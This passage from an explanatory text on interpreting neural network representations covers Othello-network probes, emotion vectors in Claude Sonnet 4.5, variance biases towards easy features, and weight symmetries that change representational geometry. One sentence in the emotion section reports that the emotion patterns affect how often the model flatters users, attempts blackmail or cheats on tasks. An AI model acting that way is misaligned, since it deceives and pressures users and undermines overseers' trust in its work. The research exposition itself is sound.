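High sensitivity is not very impressive here, because the moves determine the board completely and the input sequence therefore already has a sensitivity of 1. The untrained network probably has nearly the same sensitivity, as long as it produces a different pattern for each sequence, even if no practical probe can recover the board from those patterns. Training changed the format of the information, just as the format differs between the retina and the later stages of vision.

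The layer's specificity to any one square must be low. If it encoded 64 equally variable and independent squares and nothing else, its specificity to each would be 1/64. The actual value would also depend on what else the layer encodes, such as which discs have just changed colour. This value is hard to calculate for an artificial network because the activities are continuous, and their entropy depends on how finely the researcher bins them. Low specificity to one square doesn't count against the claim that the layer represents the board, because a population code is expected to carry information about many things at once.

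Invariance depends on which response the researcher chooses. The activity of a whole layer is not invariant, because it changes whenever another square does. Activity along the direction for "this disc is mine" is much closer to invariant, since one linear probe works whether the player to move is black or white. But Li and colleagues found that some of their probes were less accurate for squares that had just changed and for squares that had stayed the same for a long time, so the code seems to depend somewhat on a square's history as well as its current state. A stricter test would compare the patterns produced by different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

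The interventions are strong evidence of functionality. They also support the claim that the network uses a less obvious feature, the set of discs that changed colour on the latest move. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify these discs, and that removing the corresponding direction for one disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486 when they scored the predictions against the altered board. Changing the disc's owner directly had a stronger effect, so the network may use this information only as one step in working out the board.

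### Emotion concepts in a large language model

Researchers can say exactly what the Othello network should represent, but they can't for most language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) combined measurements of activity patterns with interventions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion.

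The researchers recorded the model's activity as it processed each story and averaged the patterns for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave each emotion a vector pointing from the centre of all the patterns towards the centre of its own. Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed the main directions along which activity varied in emotionally neutral text.

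The researchers next tested the vectors on prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message about a dog's death. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's activity just before its reply. The results for the 12 prompts generally matched the expected emotions, although all 12 also activated the vector for "loving", perhaps because the model was preparing a sympathetic answer. In another test, they changed only the number in a sentence about taking a painkiller. Activity along the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, so the vectors probably do not respond only to particular words.

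To test whether the model uses these patterns, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. An activity's score tended to be higher the more strongly it activated the vector for "blissful" (r = 0.71), and lower the more strongly it activated the vector for "hostile" (r = −0.74).

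They then added an emotion vector to the network's activity on the words describing half of the activities, and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the altered activities' scores by 212 points on average, which on the usual Elo scale turns an even choice into one that the activity wins about 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered the scores by 303 points, which reduces that chance to about 15%. Across 35 vectors, the size and direction of the effect closely followed the correlation measured before the intervention (r = 0.85).

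The changes were large, since each added vector was half as long as a typical activity pattern in the same layer, and the researchers added it in several layers. Scaling a vector this way makes its effects comparable between layers, but it doesn't guarantee that the activity stays within its normal range, because the model may normally vary much less along any one emotion vector. The correlation of 0.85 is the best evidence that the vectors did more than disrupt the model. All 35 had the same strength, so if they had only disrupted it, there would be no reason to expect their effects to match what the researchers had measured in undisturbed activity.

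The experiment leaves it less clear what the patterns represent. In the Othello network, a hypothesis about one square predicts a precise set of legal moves. Here, we would expect much the same change in preferences whether a vector represents "blissful" or "something pleasant". The vector also makes related words more likely, as expected if it encodes the emotion, but this effect is broad too. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes a related test on two smaller models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which compares the emotional tone of their sentences before and after similar interventions. Testing tone as well as preference could help distinguish between the possible labels, particularly for emotions that are equally pleasant or unpleasant.

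Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the patterns influence how often the model flatters users, attempts blackmail or cheats on tasks. They call this functional emotions, meaning behaviour that resembles how a person acts under an emotion and depends on internal patterns for the concept of that emotion. They do not conclude that the model feels anything, and their experiments were not designed to test whether it does.

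## The same computation with different geometries

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still arrange their activity patterns differently. A researcher who compares only the distances between patterns may then conclude that the networks do different things, or may miss something that both do. Conversely, systems that rely on different features can have matching geometries if those features are confounded in the stimuli.

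### Two features learned equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several features of each input at once. The simplest network received a list of ones and zeros. One output had to repeat the value of a single input, which is easy because a weighted sum can do it. Another had to report whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd, which no weighted sum can do. The network had to learn to ignore the rest of the list, which was random.

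The network had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. After training, it computed both features perfectly for lists outside the training set. The researchers studied the last hidden layer. Each output depends on a weighted sum of the same 64 units in that layer, so the two features play the same role once the network has computed them.

To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues used a linear regression to predict every unit's activity from the feature's value. The score is the share of the variance in the activity patterns that these predictions explain:

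share of variance = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (total squared distance of the patterns from their average)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving at the hard feature.

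An intervention showed that the network uses both directions. For each feature, the researchers took the pattern predicted when the feature is present, subtracted the pattern predicted when it is absent, and added multiples of this difference to the layer's activity. They could reverse the network's answer about one feature for every input without changing its answer about the other, unless the added change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because the patterns for its two values are closer together.

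Lampinen and colleagues also found unequal shares in other kinds of network. In the table, an encoder is the part of a transformer that processes the input, and a decoder is the part that produces the answers.

| Network and layer | Task | What explained more variance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, end of decoder | Classify strings of letters | Exact matches to a string, more than odd-or-even counts of matches |
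| Transformer, end of decoder | Classify nested brackets | Type of the first bracket, more than features of the nesting |
| Transformer, end of encoder | Classify nested brackets | Greatest depth of nesting |
| Image network without skip connections | Report an object's colour, texture and shape | Colour |
| ResNet, which has skip connections | Report an object's colour, texture and shape | Shape, although the network learned colour first |
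| Both image networks, last pooling layer | Report one object's properties and whether two others match | The object's own properties, more than the matches |

Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In the transformers, features that came earlier in the decoder's output explained more variance than later ones.

The ResNet shows that easy features don't always dominate. Dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training, can also produce an exception. When the simple network was trained with moderate dropout and a common algorithm called Adam, the hard feature ended up accounting for slightly more variance than the easy one, though the easy one had dominated until late in training. With ordinary gradient descent, the easy feature still accounted for more. All these networks were small and learned from artificial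 data, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in a large language model or a brain.

### Why harder features explain less variance

Easy features explain more variance than hard ones partly because networks usually learn them first. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training a network on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

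Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. In a smaller version of the odd-number task, the network must report whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. The two invented networks below both do this perfectly. Network P subtracts its second unit from its first, and network Q adds its two units.

| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | P: "X or Y", "X and Y" | Q: "only X", "only Y" |
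|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| X | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Y | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Both | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

In P, the patterns for X and Y are identical, and the squared distance between "neither" and "both" is 2. In Q, these two distances are swapped. The other four distances are 1 in both networks, so the RDMs have a correlation of −1 even though the networks always give the same answer. The patterns in one network can't be transformed into those in the other, because P discards which input was on, while Q discards whether both inputs were on or neither was.

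A network that mixes several such methods spreads the computation over directions that the regression on the final answer does not count. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance due to any difference among the 16 possible combinations of the four inputs. With this broader measure, the gap disappeared in networks trained on the hard feature first, but a large gap remained in networks trained on both features together. So learning order and the variety of possible methods both contribute to the gap.

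### What variance-based methods miss

In the earlier hypothetical comparison of cortex with two models, the cortex's RDM correlated at 0.99 with the RDM of a model that lacked the cortex's weaker feature. The cortex's RDM would correlate at −0.41 with that of a network that computes only the weaker feature, so RSA would suggest that this feature is absent from the cortex.

This happens in trained networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, found that networks trained to recognise both an easy and a hard feature had representations most similar to those of networks that use only the easy one. In the 2024 experiments, some networks trained on the same hard features had representations less similar to one another than to those of networks trained on easy features. This is partly because different training runs can represent a hard feature in incompatible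 ways, as P and Q do. Using cosine distance or a rank correlation did not change the overall pattern.

Other methods have the same weakness. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network's activity, its output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but accuracy for the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Each additional easy feature that a network learned moved the hard one down by one more component. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar problem, because leaving out a low-variance feature adds little to the reconstruction error. CKA also depends mainly on high-variance directions.

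The problem also affects noise ceilings that researchers estimate by comparing people. If two people compute the same feature in incompatible ways, neither person's activity will predict the part of the other's that reflects the feature. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

It is unknown whether brains have the same bias towards simple features. In *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, Han and Bonner (2026) found perceptual structure outside the leading dimensions of cortical activity, which is some evidence that the brain's weaker signals matter. This supports the warning in the subtitle of the journal version of *Representation Biases* that variance is not always a good proxy for importance.

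### Whether analysing representations can be complete

In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues argued that analysing representations can give a partial understanding of a system but may not give a complete one. The easy feature that the methods find does affect the network's output, and two networks that share it do have some computation in common. But it would be a mistake to assume that the methods have found everything important.

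Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. Only two directions in the last hidden layer of the simple network can affect its two outputs, so nearly all of the other 62 dimensions would be misleading. Interventions are better evidence, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with regression, clustering or principal components, so they may never test a hard feature that those methods miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the effect of another, making the first seem like the only cause.

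Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of behaviour. In their experiments, a researcher who knew that the network had two outputs would notice that the easy feature explains only one of them, and would keep looking. Such a description is harder to produce for an animal or a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

They use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step of the calculation can have an encrypted counterpart, even though the encryption is designed to stop anyone from reading the data. A system can therefore compute with a feature that no simple decoder finds. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason brains and trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

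### Changing the distances without changing the output

The trained networks show which geometries training happened to produce, but not how many others would have worked. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered this question exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. If x is an input, written as a column, the hidden pattern is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. As in the argument for CCA's invariance, the outgoing weights can cancel any invertible change A to the hidden patterns:

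W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The simplest case triples the activity of one hidden unit and divides its outgoing weight by three. In the example below, each hidden unit starts with an outgoing weight of 1 to its own output.

| Picture | Hidden pattern before | Hidden pattern after | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blank | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

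The squared distance between dog and car rises from 2 to 10 and that between dog and blank from 1 to 9, while that between car and blank remains 1. The correlation between the two RDMs is only 0.59, although the network gives the same output as before for every possible input. Conversely, if a researcher changes only the outgoing weights, the geometry stays the same but the network computes something else.

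Other choices of A can change the geometry much more. Braun and colleagues trained networks to report where items belong in a hierarchy and showed that one set of weights arranges the items' hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant. The network still solves the task, but the distances between these patterns do not reflect the hierarchy.

### Which solutions have a unique geometry

Braun and colleagues describe four classes of solution, all of which reach the lowest possible error on the training inputs. In the table, the size of a set of numbers is the sum of their squares.

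| Class | What it minimises besides the training error | Does the task fix the geometry? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined table W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activity plus the size of the outgoing weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of all the weights | Yes |

In the last two classes, the hidden patterns can still rotate, but the distances between them are uniquely determined. For the hierarchy, minimising hidden activity and outgoing weights gives distances that reflect only the hierarchy, while minimising all the weights gives distances that also reflect how similar the inputs are. The two geometries are identical if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

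Requiring good performance on new inputs or robustness to noisy inputs does not restrict a network to either of these classes, because both properties depend on the combined table W₂W₁, which the rescaling leaves unchanged. Robustness to noisy inputs favours the least-squares class, but networks in that class can still have different geometries.

Noise in the weights is different, because it affects W₁ and W₂ separately. In the example, if the dog unit's outgoing weight is wrong by 0.1, the output error is 0.1 times the unit's activity, which is 0.1 before the rescaling and 0.3 after it. If the incoming weight is wrong by 0.1 instead, the output error falls from 0.1 to about 0.033, because the outgoing weight is now a third of its former size. The sum of the two squared errors rises from 0.02 to about 0.091. Dividing the activity by three instead of multiplying it would raise the sum by the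 same amount.

For noise of a suitable size in each layer, Braun and colleagues prove that

expected error = (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where X contains all P inputs, the double bars followed by a 2 mean the sum of squared entries, and c is a constant. The error is therefore lowest when the hidden activity and the outgoing weights are smallest in total, which is the definition of the minimum representation norm. A network that must withstand errors in its weights has to use a geometry determined by the task.

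The class also affects comparisons between networks. In simulations, Braun and colleagues varied the weights at random within a class while keeping the output on the training inputs the same. RSA scores between networks from the least-squares class varied unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same function, while scores between networks with unique geometries stayed constant. Using regression instead of RSA did not help much, because the score depended more on the classes of the two networks than on whether they computed the same function.

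The random walks also offer an explanation for representational drift, in which the brain's activity patterns for the same stimuli change over time while perception and behaviour stay stable. A linear decoder trained at the start of a walk soon failed, but the network still gave the right answers because its outgoing weights had changed along with its hidden patterns. Drift therefore need not mean that a brain has changed what it computes, but the simulation doesn't show that drift in real brains arises this way.

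### The freedoms left in nonlinear networks

A rectifier after the hidden units rules out most choices of A, including most rotations. Tripling a unit's activity still works, because the rectifier's output triples too. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied which other changes to a nonlinear network with one hidden layer preserve its output for every input. They prove that a broad class of these changes affects the hidden activity in only three ways.

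- **Scaling** multiplies a unit's activity by a number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number.
- **Duplication** replaces a unit with several copies that share its outgoing weights.
- **Addition** inserts units that have no effect on the output, because their outgoing weights are zero or their effects cancel.

For networks with rectifiers, the table of inner products between activity patterns is therefore a sum of two parts:

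G = (α₁f₁f₁ᵀ + α₂f₂f₂ᵀ + …) + (β₁u₁u₁ᵀ + β₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …)

Each f is a column containing the activity profile of a feature the network needs, and each u is a column containing the profile of a feature it does not need. All the weights α and β are positive. Scaling and duplication change these weights, while addition introduces new u's.

By adding enough hidden units that the computation doesn't need, a researcher can make a network's geometry resemble almost any other. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible similarity scores with a fixed reference, such as a brain region, grows with the number of hidden units until it reaches a limit that does not depend on what the network computes. If the number of stimuli is at most one more than the number of input values, this limit is usually the full range from −1 to 1. For 92 photographs, 4,185 hidden units beyond the minimum would be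 enough to get arbitrarily close to a perfect match or a perfect mismatch with any reference.

Braun and colleagues had already shown something similar in practice. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that its patterns for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. This preserved the network's labels for all the training images, but not its exact outputs.

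Small weights can again make the geometry unique. If a network with rectifiers computes its function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, and a few other conditions hold, it has no unneeded features, and each needed feature affects the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the output. One condition is that the network has enough units to compute its function without cancelling pairs. Another rules out certain coincidences among the weights that would let the network divide a feature between two opposite units in more than one way. Under these conditions, adding hidden units doesn't change the geometry.

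Theiss and colleagues tested these conditions on the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random weights produced six different networks with two hidden units each, which fell into two families with almost uncorrelated geometries. All six met the conditions, so the function each network computes has a unique geometry when the weights are as small as possible. The two families have different geometries because they compute different functions, which give the same outputs for the task's four inputs but not for values in between.

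Their proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and may not cover every change that preserves a network's output. They also show which geometries are possible but not which ones training produces. Still, the result weakens one argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that fewer representations are good enough when a network must do more. If the network grows along with the task, the extra units can add as much freedom in the choice of representation as the harder task removes.

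### What geometry can still reveal

A defender of RSA can reply that real networks are not random samples from the set of possible solutions. Ordinary training does not fit a network's hidden layers to a chosen image, such as a picture of an elephant. Gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, particularly when the starting weights are small, and many engineers add a penalty on large weights. Braun and colleagues' digit network started from small weights, and its geometry clearly separated the digits before they altered it.

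Brains, too, are under pressures that make arbitrary solutions less likely. Synapses, the connections between neurons, vary in strength from moment to moment, so a brain must tolerate some noise in its weights. Activity and wiring also use resources. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* reports that the directions along which units respond are consistent between individuals and between networks with different designs, and that these directions reduce the number of active neurons and the resources needed for wiring. If different systems are under the same pressures, a match between their geometries is less likely to be a coincidence.

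It is less clear how closely trained networks match the unique geometries. If the last hidden layer in the experiment with easy and hard features had minimised its activity and outgoing weights, and the two outputs had been equally large, each feature would have explained about half of the variance required for the outputs. The actual ratio was about ten to one. This does not contradict the proofs, which do not cover such a deep network or its training objective. But it suggests that other factors, such as which feature the network learned first, can affect the geometry even when training favours small weights.

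Geometry can show how robust a computation is even when it doesn't show what function the network computes. In the rescaled example, the distances show that the dog unit is unusually sensitive to errors in its outgoing weight. In the trained networks, the small distance between the two values of the hard feature correctly indicated that a small push would reverse the answer. Robustness matters in brains because noise could easily swamp a small difference between patterns. It may also matter in artificial networks if someone compresses them by rounding their weights.

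A researcher can't tell from the RDMs alone why two networks' distances differ. The distances in P and Q differ because the networks use different intermediate steps, while those in the network with the tripled unit differ from the original's because someone rescaled that unit. The researcher can tell these cases apart by fitting a linear map between the patterns in both directions. A linear map can recover the original patterns from the rescaled ones, but not P's patterns from Q's.

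### Similar representations and equivalent interpretations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) relates the similarity of two networks' representations to the similarity of their internal algorithms. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a simplified description of the steps by which a network performs a task. Many networks can implement the same interpretation, so they count two interpretations as equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both.

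Nobody can list all those networks, but a researcher can generate some of them by altering parts of a network that do not matter for the task. Sun and Toneva compare each altered version with its original and with the other network, measuring how well a linear map can turn one set of patterns into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, both comparisons should be equally likely to give the closer match. Their score is 1 when each comparison gives the closer match half the time, and 0 when each network always matches its own altered version better.

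They tested the score on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so these differences in method could not have been found by comparing accuracy alone.

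Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences that name two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family share one mechanism for this and models in the Pythia family share another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Sun and Toneva relied on those earlier studies to decide which parts of each model they could safely alter, so the method still requires the work of finding a mechanism.

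They also prove limits on how far the interpretations of two networks can differ. Let D be the distance between the interpretations and R the distance between the networks' representations. Under certain assumptions,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + R + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

D ≥ (R − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ. Each δ measures how far a network's layers are from having a simple linear relationship with its output. Δ is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. ω measures what the representations leave out about the underlying mechanism, and L measures how much a small change in the mechanism can change the representations.

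The upper limit is useful only when the κ's are small. Suppose R is 0.1 and the δ's, Δ and 2ω add up to 0.2. If each κ is 0.1, the interpretations can differ by at most 0.5. If each κ is 5, the limit is 10.3, and the researcher can conclude almost nothing from the close match in representations. A large κ means that one interpretation allows very different internal activity, the kind of freedom Braun and colleagues found in linear networks.

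A researcher can use the lower limit to infer that two networks have different interpretations from a difference in their representations. If R is 1, the δ's and Δ add up to 0.2, and L is 3, then D is at least 0.2. If L is 79, D could be as small as 0.01, because a tiny difference in mechanism could have produced the whole difference in activity. Sun and Toneva measure R with linear maps in both directions, so tripling a unit's activity would not by itself make two networks look different, whereas in RSA it would. The δ's are hard to keep small, because early layers of a deep network often have no simple linear relationship with its output.
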